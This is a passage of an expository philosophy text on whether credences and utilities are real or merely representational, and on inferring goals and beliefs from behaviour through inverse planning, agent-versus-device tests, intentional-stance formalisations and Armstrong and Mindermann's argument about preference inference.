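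Unlike constructivism, this approach allows that a person can have credences and utilities and fail to act on them. It also allows credences to obey the laws of probability for reasons unrelated to choice. For this, Easwaran relies on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Given certain assumptions about how to measure closeness to the truth, Joyce shows that for any credences that break the laws, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however things turn out.

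But Easwaran's rules are about what Anna ought to prefer, so they don't show that she has these credences and utilities or that her choices follow from them. The trade-offs also require facts about how far apart her outcomes are in value. Easwaran leaves open what feature of a person's psychology determines these distances, and allows that the answer may lead back to representation theorems. On Ramsey's definition, being dry but encumbered is exactly halfway in value between being wet and being dry and free if Anna would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and letting a coin toss decide between the other two. A realist who rejects that definition has to explain what else in Anna's psychology could make the halfway claim true.

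## When two attributions say the same thing

Even if Anna's preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, we can describe them with functions other than the standard pair from his theorem. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that her preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as long as we change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities.

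### Zynda's alternative

Zynda replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, giving a scale from 1 for an impossibility to 10 for a certainty. If Anna's credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in a dry day, they become 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, even though it is certain that the day will be either rainy or dry, and certainty is 10 on this scale. To recover her preferences, we subtract 1 from each number before multiplying it by a utility. Taking the umbrella then scores 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45, and leaving it scores 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36. These are nine times the old scores of 5 and 4. The same is true of every act she could consider, so her acts keep the same ranking and none of her choices could be evidence for one description over the other.

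Zynda concludes that a person we can represent as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. This matters for probabilism, the view that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. Someone who defends probabilism with a representation theorem could give up realism about credences, or treat credences as purely qualitative. Otherwise she needs a further argument, perhaps from simplicity, that the standard description is the only true one.

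Hájek (2008), in *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, gives a reply he calls "flat-footed". He defines probabilism by the standard laws of probability, so a function that breaks them is not a probability function. He replies that anyone who wants to allow 9p + 1 because it can be converted into a probability function should restate probabilism to say so.

Elliott answers Hájek in a draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. He points out that the laws of probability apply to functions, and credences are not functions. He suspects that credences are patterns of connection in the brain, which we identify by their usual role in responding to evidence and guiding behaviour. Probabilism can then only mean that rational credences have a structure that some probability function represents accurately. This could be true even if 9p + 1 represents the same structure. Hájek's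 definition excludes Zynda's numbers only if we add that at most one set of numbers can be correct.

### Three kinds of realism

Elliott calls this added assumption "numerical realism". He thinks newcomers to decision theory often make it, and the assumption would be natural if Anna had the figure 0.6 in mind. But hardly anyone holds the parallel view about utilities, because we can change their zero or unit without affecting anyone's preferences.

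"Scalar realists" apply this reasoning to credences. If we write Anna's credences as 6 and 4 on a scale of 10 and keep the usual formula, taking the umbrella scores 50 and leaving it scores 40. Scalar realists think a credence is a quantity like length, so 0.6 and 6 out of 10 differ only as metres and inches do. But they think replacing each credence p with 9p + 1 describes a different psychology, because the usual formula would then give scores that depend on how we divide the possibilities. Taking the umbrella would score 55 if we counted rain as one possibility, and 60 if we counted showers and downpours separately.

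Elliott is a "structural realist". He thinks scalar realists are wrong to keep the formula fixed when they change the numbers, and he uses length to explain why. A two-metre plank and a three-metre plank laid end to end measure five metres. If we instead write each length as a power of ten, the planks measure 100 and 1,000, and together they measure 100,000. We now multiply the numbers instead of adding them, although the planks are the same.

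We also have to rewrite any law that involves length. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring equals its stiffness times the distance it stretches. If the stiffness is 2 newtons per metre, stretching the spring by 3 metres takes 6 newtons. On the new scale, 3 metres is written as 1,000, so the old formula would give 2,000 newtons. If we also write force as a power of ten, the law becomes force equals distance raised to the power of stiffness. This gives 1,000² = 10⁶, which is how we now write 6 newtons.

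We can do the same with Anna's credences by replacing p with 10ᵖ. Her credence in rain becomes about 3.98 and her credence in a dry day about 2.51, and they multiply to 10 instead of adding to 1. To score an act, we raise each credence to the power of the act's utility in that weather and multiply the results. Taking the umbrella scores 3.98⁵ × 2.51⁵ = 10⁵, and leaving it scores 3.98⁰ × 2.51¹⁰ = 10⁴ (using the unrounded credences). The expected utilities of 5 and 4 are now the exponents. Structural realists regard this description and Zynda's as new notation for the psychology the standard theory already describes.

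### What two descriptions must have in common

If two descriptions said the same thing whenever they gave the same preferences, structural realism would be no different from constructivism. Elliott therefore sets a stricter test. It compares whole theories, so the conversion between them has to work for every person whom the standard theory could describe. It has three requirements:

- **Independence.** Expected utility theory treats credences and utilities as separate factors, so any probability function can go with any utility function. Their counterparts in the other theory must combine just as freely.
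- **Internal structure.** One fixed rule must turn each old credence into a new one, and another must do the same for utilities. Each rule must be reversible, and may look only at the old number.
- **Preferences.** A pair of functions must fit a set of preferences in one theory exactly when their counterparts fit it in the other.

Zynda's numbers pass because each new credence is nine times the old one plus 1, the utilities stay the same, and the new credences can go with any utility function. The powers of ten pass too, as does any reversible renumbering of credences if we adjust the formula to match. We could even record how much Anna doubts that it will rain, which is 1 − p.

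Rank-dependent utility theory provides a description that fails. It adds a "risk function", r, which determines how much weight a person gives to her chance of a better outcome. For an act with two possible outcomes, the formula is

V(A) = U(worse) + r(Cr(better)) × (U(better) − U(worse)),

where Cr(better) is her credence that she will get the better one. If r leaves every credence unchanged, this is just expected utility. If r turns 0.5 into 0.3, she is cautious, because she gives an even chance of something better less than half the weight of a certainty.

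We can describe Anna as having a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in a dry day if we give her a risk function that turns 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.4. Leaving the umbrella still scores 0 + 0.4 × (10 − 0) = 4, taking it still scores 5, and every other bet on rain also keeps its old score. These credences obey the laws of probability, unlike Zynda's numbers.

According to Elliott, the usual reading of rank-dependent theory is that someone who maximises expected utility has a risk function that leaves credences unchanged. On that reading, the new description attributes an attitude to risk to Anna that the standard description doesn't. The credence and the risk function could also be treated as two components of what the standard theory represents as a single credence of 0.6. The new description would then be a more detailed account of her, and the 0.7 would represent only one of the components.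 On either reading, the new description includes a claim about Anna that the standard one doesn't.

The table shows which descriptions are equivalent to the standard one under each view. The last row concerns utilities that vary with the weather.

| Description | Numerical realism | Scalar realism | Structural realism | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences out of 10 | no | yes | yes | yes |
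| 9p + 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10ᵖ | no | no | yes | yes |
| Other credences with a risk function | no | no | no | yes |
| Other credences with utilities that vary | no | no | no | yes |

### Trading belief against desire

When Anna chose between holidays, her credence in rain was 0.25, and Venice and Paris had utilities of 1 and 0.5. Suppose instead that her credence in rain is 0.5, but she values every prize half as much if it rains and 1.5 times as much if it stays dry. Under both attributions, an offer of Venice if it rains and Paris if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.625.

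| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Rival description | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.625 |

Each offer gets the same total both ways, because what we add to her credence in a state we take away from the value of her prizes there. Decision theorists call utilities that vary in this way "state-dependent". If p is her original probability function and q is the one we want to attribute to her, we give outcome O in state S the utility

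v(O, S) = (p(S) / q(S)) × U(O).

This works for any q that gives positive probability to every state that p does. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows how far this freedom goes. If none of the people we are studying rules out any state, we could describe them all as having the same credences, however differently they bet. We can even replace a credence of zero with a positive one. Instead of saying that Anna is certain it won't snow, we can say that she thinks it might but wouldn't care which prize she got if it did.

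Savage's axioms exclude some state-dependent utilities, such as those on which Anna prefers Paris to the dinner if it rains and the dinner to Paris if it doesn't. But they don't rule out the rival description, because multiplying all her utilities in a state by the same positive number changes neither their order nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Paris is still halfway between nothing and Venice whether or not it rains. Baccelli therefore finds an asymmetry between belief and desire. Apart from states she treats as impossible, Anna's preferences determine her ranking of the prizes in each state and the relative gaps between them, but they hardly constrain her credences.

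The rival fails Elliott's test because no fixed rule converts the old utilities into the new ones. Venice had a utility of 1, which would have to become 0.5 in rain and 1.5 on a dry day, but a fixed rule gives only one new utility for each old one. The rival therefore differs from the standard description about Anna's desires, since it implies that she would get three times as much out of Venice on a dry afternoon as on a wet one.

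This verdict depends on a judgement about what corresponds to what. Elliott pairs Venice in the old theory with both Venice in rain and Venice on a dry day in the new one. His definition formally allows stranger pairings, and he accepts that some of them might make other theories count as equivalent. He regards such results as curiosities if the pairing makes no sense. That is reasonable here, but it means we need a view of what the numbers describe, as well as the mathematics, to tell whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

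### Evidence from outside her choices

Constructivists can treat the standard pair as a convenient choice because it needs only one utility for each prize. The rival needs one for each prize in each kind of weather, or an extra pair of multipliers. That makes it a longer description of the same pattern in Anna's preferences, so someone who only wants to summarise them has no reason to use it.

But the longer description is sometimes true. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines that you want to know who will win an election in a remote country, so you watch how a local expert bets. She believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no prize would matter to her afterwards. She therefore won't bet on him, and you would wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose.

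He also discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. His credence in success is 0.5. If she survives, a sum of money will have a utility equal to the number of pounds. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and the utility will be the square root of that number. He can bet either that the operation will fail or on an event that can happen only if it succeeds, in which his credence is 0.1. With a prize of £100, the bets have expected utilities of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the bet on the less likely event. With a prize of £9, they have expected utilities of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he prefers the bet on failure. His two choices imply opposite rankings of which event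 is more likely, although his beliefs are coherent.

In that version he breaks one of Savage's axioms, so the theorist at least has a warning. The theorist would have none if Mrs Smith's death halved the value of every sum to her husband. Failure would then carry a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in his choices and success a weight of 0.5. Savage's method would therefore assign him a credence of one third in failure, although his actual credence is one half. If Mrs Smith relied on this figure, she would go into the operation mistaken about her husband's opinion.

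Alternatively, we can ask people what they believe. If Mr Smith says that failure is as likely as success, or Anna says that she expects a dry afternoon, their answers are evidence about their credences that doesn't depend on what they want from a bet. Economists usually prefer to infer beliefs from preferences, partly to ensure that these are the beliefs on which a person is ready to act. Baccelli argues that no complete solution can rely on choices alone, and that we also need preferences that go beyond choice, such as preferences about situations that a person can only imagine.

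Watching Anna respond to new information would help less than one might expect. Suppose a forecast raises her credence in rain from 0.25 to 0.6. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the same forecast would raise a credence of 0.5 to about 0.82. If her prizes still count half as much in rain and one and a half times as much in dry weather, both descriptions will again fit her new preferences.

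It would help more if a forecaster whom Anna trusted put the chance of rain at exactly one half. We could then offer her either Venice if it rains or Venice if it doesn't. She should be indifferent under the standard description, but under the rival she should much prefer the dry-day offer, which is worth 0.75 to her rather than 0.25. If she is indifferent, we have a good reason to reject the rival, but only because we assumed that she believed the forecaster. We could also use her past experience. If it has rained on about a quarter of similar afternoons, and we assume that she learns from what she sees, a credence of 0.25 is more plausible than 0.5. These rationality assumptions about how people form beliefs can help us choose between the two descriptions, which an assumption about how people choose can't do.

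### Facts and conventions

A realist can treat the order of Anna's utilities and the relative sizes of the gaps between them as facts about her, but not their zero or unit. The realist must also hold that there is a fact about whether Venice would be worth as much to Anna in the rain as on a dry day. Anna's preferences don't settle this, and we can't infer her credences from her bets until we know it.

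It is less obvious which features of a probability function could be facts. Zynda suggested that realists should accept only the features that all the alternative functions share. Philosophers usually take this to leave only order, so Anna could be more confident of a dry day than of rain, but not three times as confident. Elliott allows that Zynda may have meant something less restrictive, but rejects the principle either way. When two planks are laid end to end, their lengths in metres add up, and this is a fact about the planks even though on a powers-of-ten scale the numbers are multiplied instead. Similarly, if Anna's credences are 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for a dry day, the second is three times the first. On the scale of 10ᵖ they are about 1.78 and 5.62, and the same fact is represented by the second being the cube of the first.

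This still doesn't settle what makes "three times as confident" true of a person. In another manuscript, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott explains that a ratio of credences needs some basis in the person's psychology, because a ratio between two numbers may merely reflect the choice of scale, as with temperatures in Fahrenheit.

We can sometimes work out how many times more confident someone is of one thing than another from her comparisons of confidence alone, without asking what she would choose. Suppose Anna thinks that tomorrow will bring exactly one of sunshine, rain, hail and snow. She is as confident of sunshine as of the other three together, and equally confident of rain, hail and snow. If credences add up in the usual way, sunshine must have half of her confidence and rain a sixth, so she is three times as confident of sunshine as of rain.

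But if she distinguishes only rain and no rain, and is more confident of no rain, her credence in rain could be 0.25 or 0.4. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* argues that in some such cases the ratio between her two credences depends on how confidence trades off against desire. Suppose prizes are worth the same to Anna in all weathers, and she would give up Venice if it rains in exchange for a prize worth a third as much if it stays dry. She then gives a dry day three times the weight of rain. As a realist, Elliott means only that the strength of her confidence shows in how much desire it can outweigh, not that her confidence consists in such preferences.

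The philosopher James Joyce has suggested that, as with temperatures in Celsius, only differences between credences can be compared in this way, not the credences themselves. If Elliott is right, it could be a fact about Anna that she is three times as confident of a dry day as of rain. Writing this as 0.75 and 0.25, or adding credences instead of multiplying them, would still be a convention.

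## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

Even if Anna's preferences were complete and coherent, more than one pair of utility and probability functions could describe them. Usually we know much less about a person. We see some of what she does, and have to infer what she wants, what she believes and how well she acts on both. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have all tried to formalise this problem. Each of their solutions assumes something about how goals lead to actions, and we may not be able to work out the right assumption from behaviour alone.

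### Planning in reverse

If we know where someone is going and what is in her way, we can predict her route. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people infer goals by running this prediction backwards with Bayes's rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We calculate the right-hand side for each possible goal, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

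The first factor on the right requires a rationality assumption. Baker and colleagues assume that every step has a cost until the person reaches her goal, so the best route is the shortest, and that she sometimes makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often. The probability that she chooses an option is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably she picks the lowest-cost option. She chooses at random if β is 0 and almost never errs if it is very large.

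Suppose a walker is heading for either a café or a bookshop and has to get past a wall with a gap in it. We can treat her route as a single choice to keep the calculation short.

| Goal | Round the wall | Through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 10 steps | 11 steps |
| Bookshop | 13 steps | 10 steps |

Let β be 0.5. If she wants the café, the probability that she goes round the wall is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁵·⁵), or about 0.62. If she wants the bookshop, it is about 0.18. If we thought both goals equally likely before seeing her go round, the probability that she wants the café is now 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.18), or about 0.77. With a β of 2 it would be above 0.99, because such a reliable walker would hardly ever take a three-step detour. We can infer something about her goal from her route only because she could have taken another one. If the wall had no gap, she would have to go round it whatever she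 wanted, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

Baker and colleagues tested this account by having people watch a circle move through simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway, and rated how likely the circle was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The researchers compared these judgments with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the circle has just moved towards. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

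| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model. Their predictions differed when the circle's latest steps suited two goals equally but it had earlier gone round a wall instead of through the gap. People then thought one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, as the planning models predicted, while the simple rule gave the two goals about the same probability. No single version of inverse planning performed best in all three experiments, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5. The results therefore support inverse planning in general better than they support any one account of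 what people suppose a goal to be.

The third experiment also dealt with the problem that we can explain any path perfectly by supposing enough stops along it. Bayes's rule counters this when complicated goals start with lower probabilities, much as a longer model is justified only if it removes enough errors. A man who passes the market on his way home from work may have made the detour by accident, but if he also passes it on his way home from the doctor's, he probably means to go there. People judged the circle in the same way, becoming more confident of a stop when paths from different starting points went through the same square.

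These experiments concern how people attribute goals, not whether the attributions are true. The researchers chose the circle's paths, and the circle had no goals. The researchers also told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, so participants didn't have to decide whether to take the intentional stance. The models assumed that the circle could see the whole maze, so nobody had to attribute a false belief to it.

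### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask when an observer should treat a system as having goals. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A program that plays Go is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the numbers that determine its moves. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

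They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on the square in front of it and its previous move. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, but made mistakes at some unknown rate. For each kind of system, the observer averages over all the possibilities to find how probable the actual moves were. Starting from even odds,

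P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)).

The better hypothesis also gives the shorter description of the moves when we encode them as compactly as possible. The table shows some of the results, converted to bits.

| Movement | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
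| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the triangle that went straight to a balloon was over 900 times more likely to be an agent than a device. The slow triangle was also classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few devices would have reached it. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although someone might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

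Each move is in one of four directions, so listing it takes 2 bits. Listing the 25 circling steps would take 50 bits, fewer than describing them as an agent's moves. Listing the random steps would take 200 bits, fewer than either description, so by Dennett's criterion neither kind of description captures a pattern. The formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the random triangle is a device, because it only compares the two kinds of description and cannot reject both.

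A more serious objection is that the experimenters chose the goals by hand. In one trial the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing this path as an agent's takes 133 bits if agents have to keep a single goal and 44 if they can change goals, while describing it as a device's takes 93. So the choice between agent and device depended on which goals the observer considered. If she considers every possible goal, she will have to include the goal of making exactly the moves that the triangle made, and a goal of that kind can be found for any behaviour.

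Orseau and colleagues recognise that a wider choice of goals can make everything look like an agent, at least when they penalise devices for slow computation but don't penalise agents for planning. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal's description twice. This also penalises ordinary complicated goals, and they give no independent reason for it. Without any penalty for computation, the opposite problem arises, because a device's description can include a program that plans, so describing any agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits.

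The method also treats having a goal as acting optimally with occasional random slips. An average chess player is plainly trying to win, but his mistakes aren't random. He repeatedly overlooks the same kinds of threat, or has a false belief about what his opponent can do. The general theory allows an agent to be uncertain about its surroundings and learn about them, but in the experiments every agent planned with the true map. If a person took a long detour because she wrongly thought a corridor was blocked, the method would treat the detour as random slips.

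Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. They hold that any physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and that the probability measures how much sense each description makes to someone with particular background knowledge. Dennett's position is less relative, since he holds that how well the intentional stance would work is an objective fact. The two positions are compatible if we specify the observer, because there is then a fact about which description would serve her better.

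### Every attribution that fits

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider all the goals and beliefs that would fit a system, rather than only those on a list prepared in advance. They suppose that a theorist knows the system's whole policy, meaning how it would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist then imagines a "teleo-environment", which is a world for the system to act in, with an event that counts as success. If no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it is in that world and wanting to succeed there. The imagined world need not resemble the real one, so the attribution covers beliefs as well as goals.

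Every system has some permissible attribution, if only a trivial one. If we attribute to a system the belief that success is equally likely whatever it does, every policy counts as equally good, and the attribution predicts nothing. An attribution is more useful if it makes the system's policy the only best policy, since anyone who knew the goal and beliefs could then work out exactly what the system would do.

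*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a system has such an attribution exactly when its policy is deterministic. If a policy that chooses randomly between two actions is optimal, always choosing either one is just as good, so the random policy can't be the only best one. For a deterministic policy, the theorist can always attribute to the system a belief that it will permanently lose any chance of success if it ever does anything else. A clock, for example, would be treated as believing that it can never succeed once it has shown the wrong time.

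The theorem assumes that the system can follow any policy. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. Without memory, his uniquely best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of taking the right one.

They also work out how an attribution should change as the system acts and receives new information. Suppose Anna wants her friend to know that their lunch is off. She has left a note at the friend's house, and thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the friend has seen it and stayed at home. Otherwise the friend is on her way to the café. Anna can ring either place. She is more likely to reach her friend at home, but a call there would only repeat what the note said. Ringing the house leaves the probability that her friend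 gets the news at 0.9, while ringing the café raises it to 1. So she rings the café, as she would if she were sure that her friend was there.

McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update an attribution using what the system has observed and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this "value-laden filtering". In the example, it gives Anna the belief that her friend is at the café. They also show that we can instead redefine the goal so that only the first success counts, and then update the beliefs by Bayes's rule as usual. Anna then believes that her friend is probably at home, but sees no point in ringing there. Both attributions predict the same call, although they give her different beliefs.

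This is part of their case that an attribution belongs to the observer. They think an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards a system, and can apply it in more than one way. They treat descriptions of a robot's mechanism and of its goals as compatible explanations of the same behaviour. In the companion paper, McGregor and colleagues add that their results call into question Orseau and colleagues' proposed way of telling agents from non-agents.

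The theorem rules out testing only whether some attribution fits, because one always does. We can still compare how well descriptions predict and how short they are. The description of the clock's imagined disaster already includes the clock's whole behaviour, so we learn nothing new from it. The same is true of the lectern that wanted to stay where it was. McGregor and colleagues admit that they can't yet tell from their theory which attributions are better, though they suspect that limits on memory and computation will help. They also set aside the system's inner workings and its real surroundings. If Anna has just looked out at the rain, we have a good reason to think she believes it is raining, but they deliberately ignore that reason. So even though their theory allows many attributions, there may still be a fact about which is right.

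### One policy, many goals

People who try to infer goals from behaviour usually assume that the behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we have to infer how rational a person is at the same time as what she wants. They divide a policy into two parts. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents her goal. A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and represents all her skill, habits and biases. The pair fits her policy, π, if

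p(R) = π.

Even if we knew a person's policy completely, so that more observation couldn't help, any reward function could still fit her behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

Suppose Anna takes an umbrella whenever rain is likely, except on Mondays, when she is in a hurry. We would naturally say that she wants to stay dry and is forgetful on Mondays. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument yields four other attributions that fit her behaviour just as well.

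| What Anna wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Well, except on Mondays |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She does the same whatever she wants |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the worst action |
| To get wet | Badly, except on Mondays |

In the second row, each action that belongs to her policy has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0, so a perfect planner reproduces the policy. In the third row all the rewards are 0, and the planner contains the policy. The last two rows reverse earlier ones. For any planner p we can define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

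(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

All five attributions predict the same behaviour, including the forgotten umbrella on Mondays, but they differ in what a friend who wants to help her should do. On the first, he should remind her about the umbrella on Mondays. On the second, he should leave her alone, and on the last, he should hide the umbrella for the rest of the week. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow from earlier work implies that if he can't rule out any goal, whatever he does might turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

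We could choose the simplest attribution, but simplicity can favour the sensible one only by a limited amount. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy takes 1,000 bits, and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 20. Any pair that fits the policy must then take at least 980 bits, because otherwise adding the instruction would give us a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits. We can build the second attribution from the policy by adding a few instructions, such as "reward these actions and no others" and "choose the highest reward". If these take 30 bits, the total is 1,030, so the sensible attribution can be at most 50 bits shorter. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth rows.

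As with the bar-code frames, these lengths depend on the language we choose. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which instructions like these are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A hypothesis within 50 bits of the shortest description can also be far less probable than the shortest one. If each extra bit halves the probability, a difference of 50 bits gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. So we need to know whether the sensible attribution is shorter than the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer. One of their reasons is that it has to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible attribution would have to specify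 the size of this effect for each person and product. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who divides a policy into goals and mistakes would then be adding information about their own culture and history that the policy doesn't contain.

This conjecture is open to doubt, because nobody knows the shortest program for a person's behaviour. If Anna's behaviour really comes from a few lasting desires and some particular bad habits, the shortest program for her policy may work by listing them. The second attribution would then have to include that whole program and add its extra instructions, so the sensible one would be shorter.

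The reply does not count against the last row. "Choose the lowest" is as short as "choose the highest", and a list of rewards for getting wet is as short as a list of rewards for staying dry. A preference for short descriptions therefore gives us no reason to say that Anna wants to stay dry and usually succeeds rather than that she wants to get wet and usually fails.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd attributions survive if we also count computing time, though for two of them the planner must be able to read the program that produces the rewards. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function still allows attributions that put everything into the other part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long still allows someone to say that Anna has no goal in the mornings and that in the afternoons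 she perfectly pursues the goal of doing exactly what she does.

### What else could decide

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or rationality that we can't learn from behaviour alone. They compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share such assumptions.

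Inverse planning assumes that people mostly choose well and make random mistakes. This assumption is strong enough to rule out the hypothesis that Anna wants to get wet, but it misleads us when someone keeps making the same mistake. One example is the man who buys chocolate although he knows it will give him hives. We might expect him to buy it on 20 per cent of days if he mainly wanted to avoid hives, and on 80 per cent if he didn't mind them. Each purchase would then multiply the odds that he doesn't mind by four, and five days in a row would multiply them by 1,024, even though he may have regretted every bar.

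Researchers have therefore tried assumptions between these extremes. Some allow for particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate the bias and the goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a more flexible method, which they call promising. It starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts that planner to fit someone who errs systematically. The method assumes that the right planner is somewhere near a rational one, which is weaker than assuming that people are nearly rational but would still exclude an Anna who always picks the worst option.

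Evidence from inside a person might also decide between attributions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let him beat her, but he is betting as confidently as if he had it. She matches his bet, and whoever has the better hand will take the money. Perhaps she wants to win and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and believes from his confidence that he has the cards. Both explanations make her choice rational, but they attribute opposite goals to her.

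If Alice were a computer program, we could look at how she reached the decision. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and match the bet if that chance was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour, and match the bet if it was below one half. But we could tell them apart only if we knew that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" stood for that chance. Brain states have no labels, so we would need a further theory of what they represent. Watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would usually settle the matter in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this also relies on assumptions about how she chooses.

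We could ask a person what she wants, but we would have to assume that she knows and answers honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Such reports shouldn't be treated as final, but even unreliable evidence can favour one attribution over another.

### Lewis and Davidson on interpretation

Philosophers had discussed the same problem decades earlier. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and asks how these facts settle what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis answers with a set of constraints. One is that we should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life. Another is that these beliefs and desires should give him good reasons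 for what he does.

These constraints exclude the odd attributions to Anna. Few people brought up as she was would want to get wet on every day but Monday, and if she wanted nothing, she would have no reason to carry an umbrella. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the constraints are normative assumptions, and her behaviour doesn't force us to accept them. Lewis thought of them as part of our ordinary theory of persons, which gives words like "belief" and "desire" their meaning. If he is right, someone who says that Anna wants to get wet and always chooses badly has changed the meaning of "want" rather than made a risky guess about her. This answers the stranger attributions well, but it helps less with the man who buys chocolate, because both explanations of his behaviour use "want" in the ordinary sense.

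Lewis doubted that two attributions could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still differ about what someone believes or wants. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He was more willing to accept indeterminacy when no attribution fits perfectly and several compromises fit about equally well.

Donald Davidson was less troubled by indeterminacy. He thought that when two interpretations of a person both fit all the evidence, they state the same facts in different ways. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

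Suppose we reverse the attribution by multiplying all of Anna's utilities by −1 and saying that she chooses whatever has the lowest score. We could do this for anybody and convert the numbers back again, so the new scale records how much she would mind each outcome instead of how much she wants it. The reversed attribution is a rival to the original only if high numbers still stand for what she wants. We should then expect her to be pleased when she gets soaked, and we can check whether she is.

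The comparison doesn't fit the attribution that Anna wants to do exactly what she does. Someone else might enjoy walking to work in the rain on Mondays and want to stay dry on other days. If she had the same policy as Anna, this attribution would describe them identically, and nobody could convert it back into one that distinguishes a forgetful person from one who likes Monday rain. A constructivist might reply that there is no difference between them, but he would have to ignore the evidence that the forgetful one will be annoyed when she gets wet.

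### Ella's two interpreters

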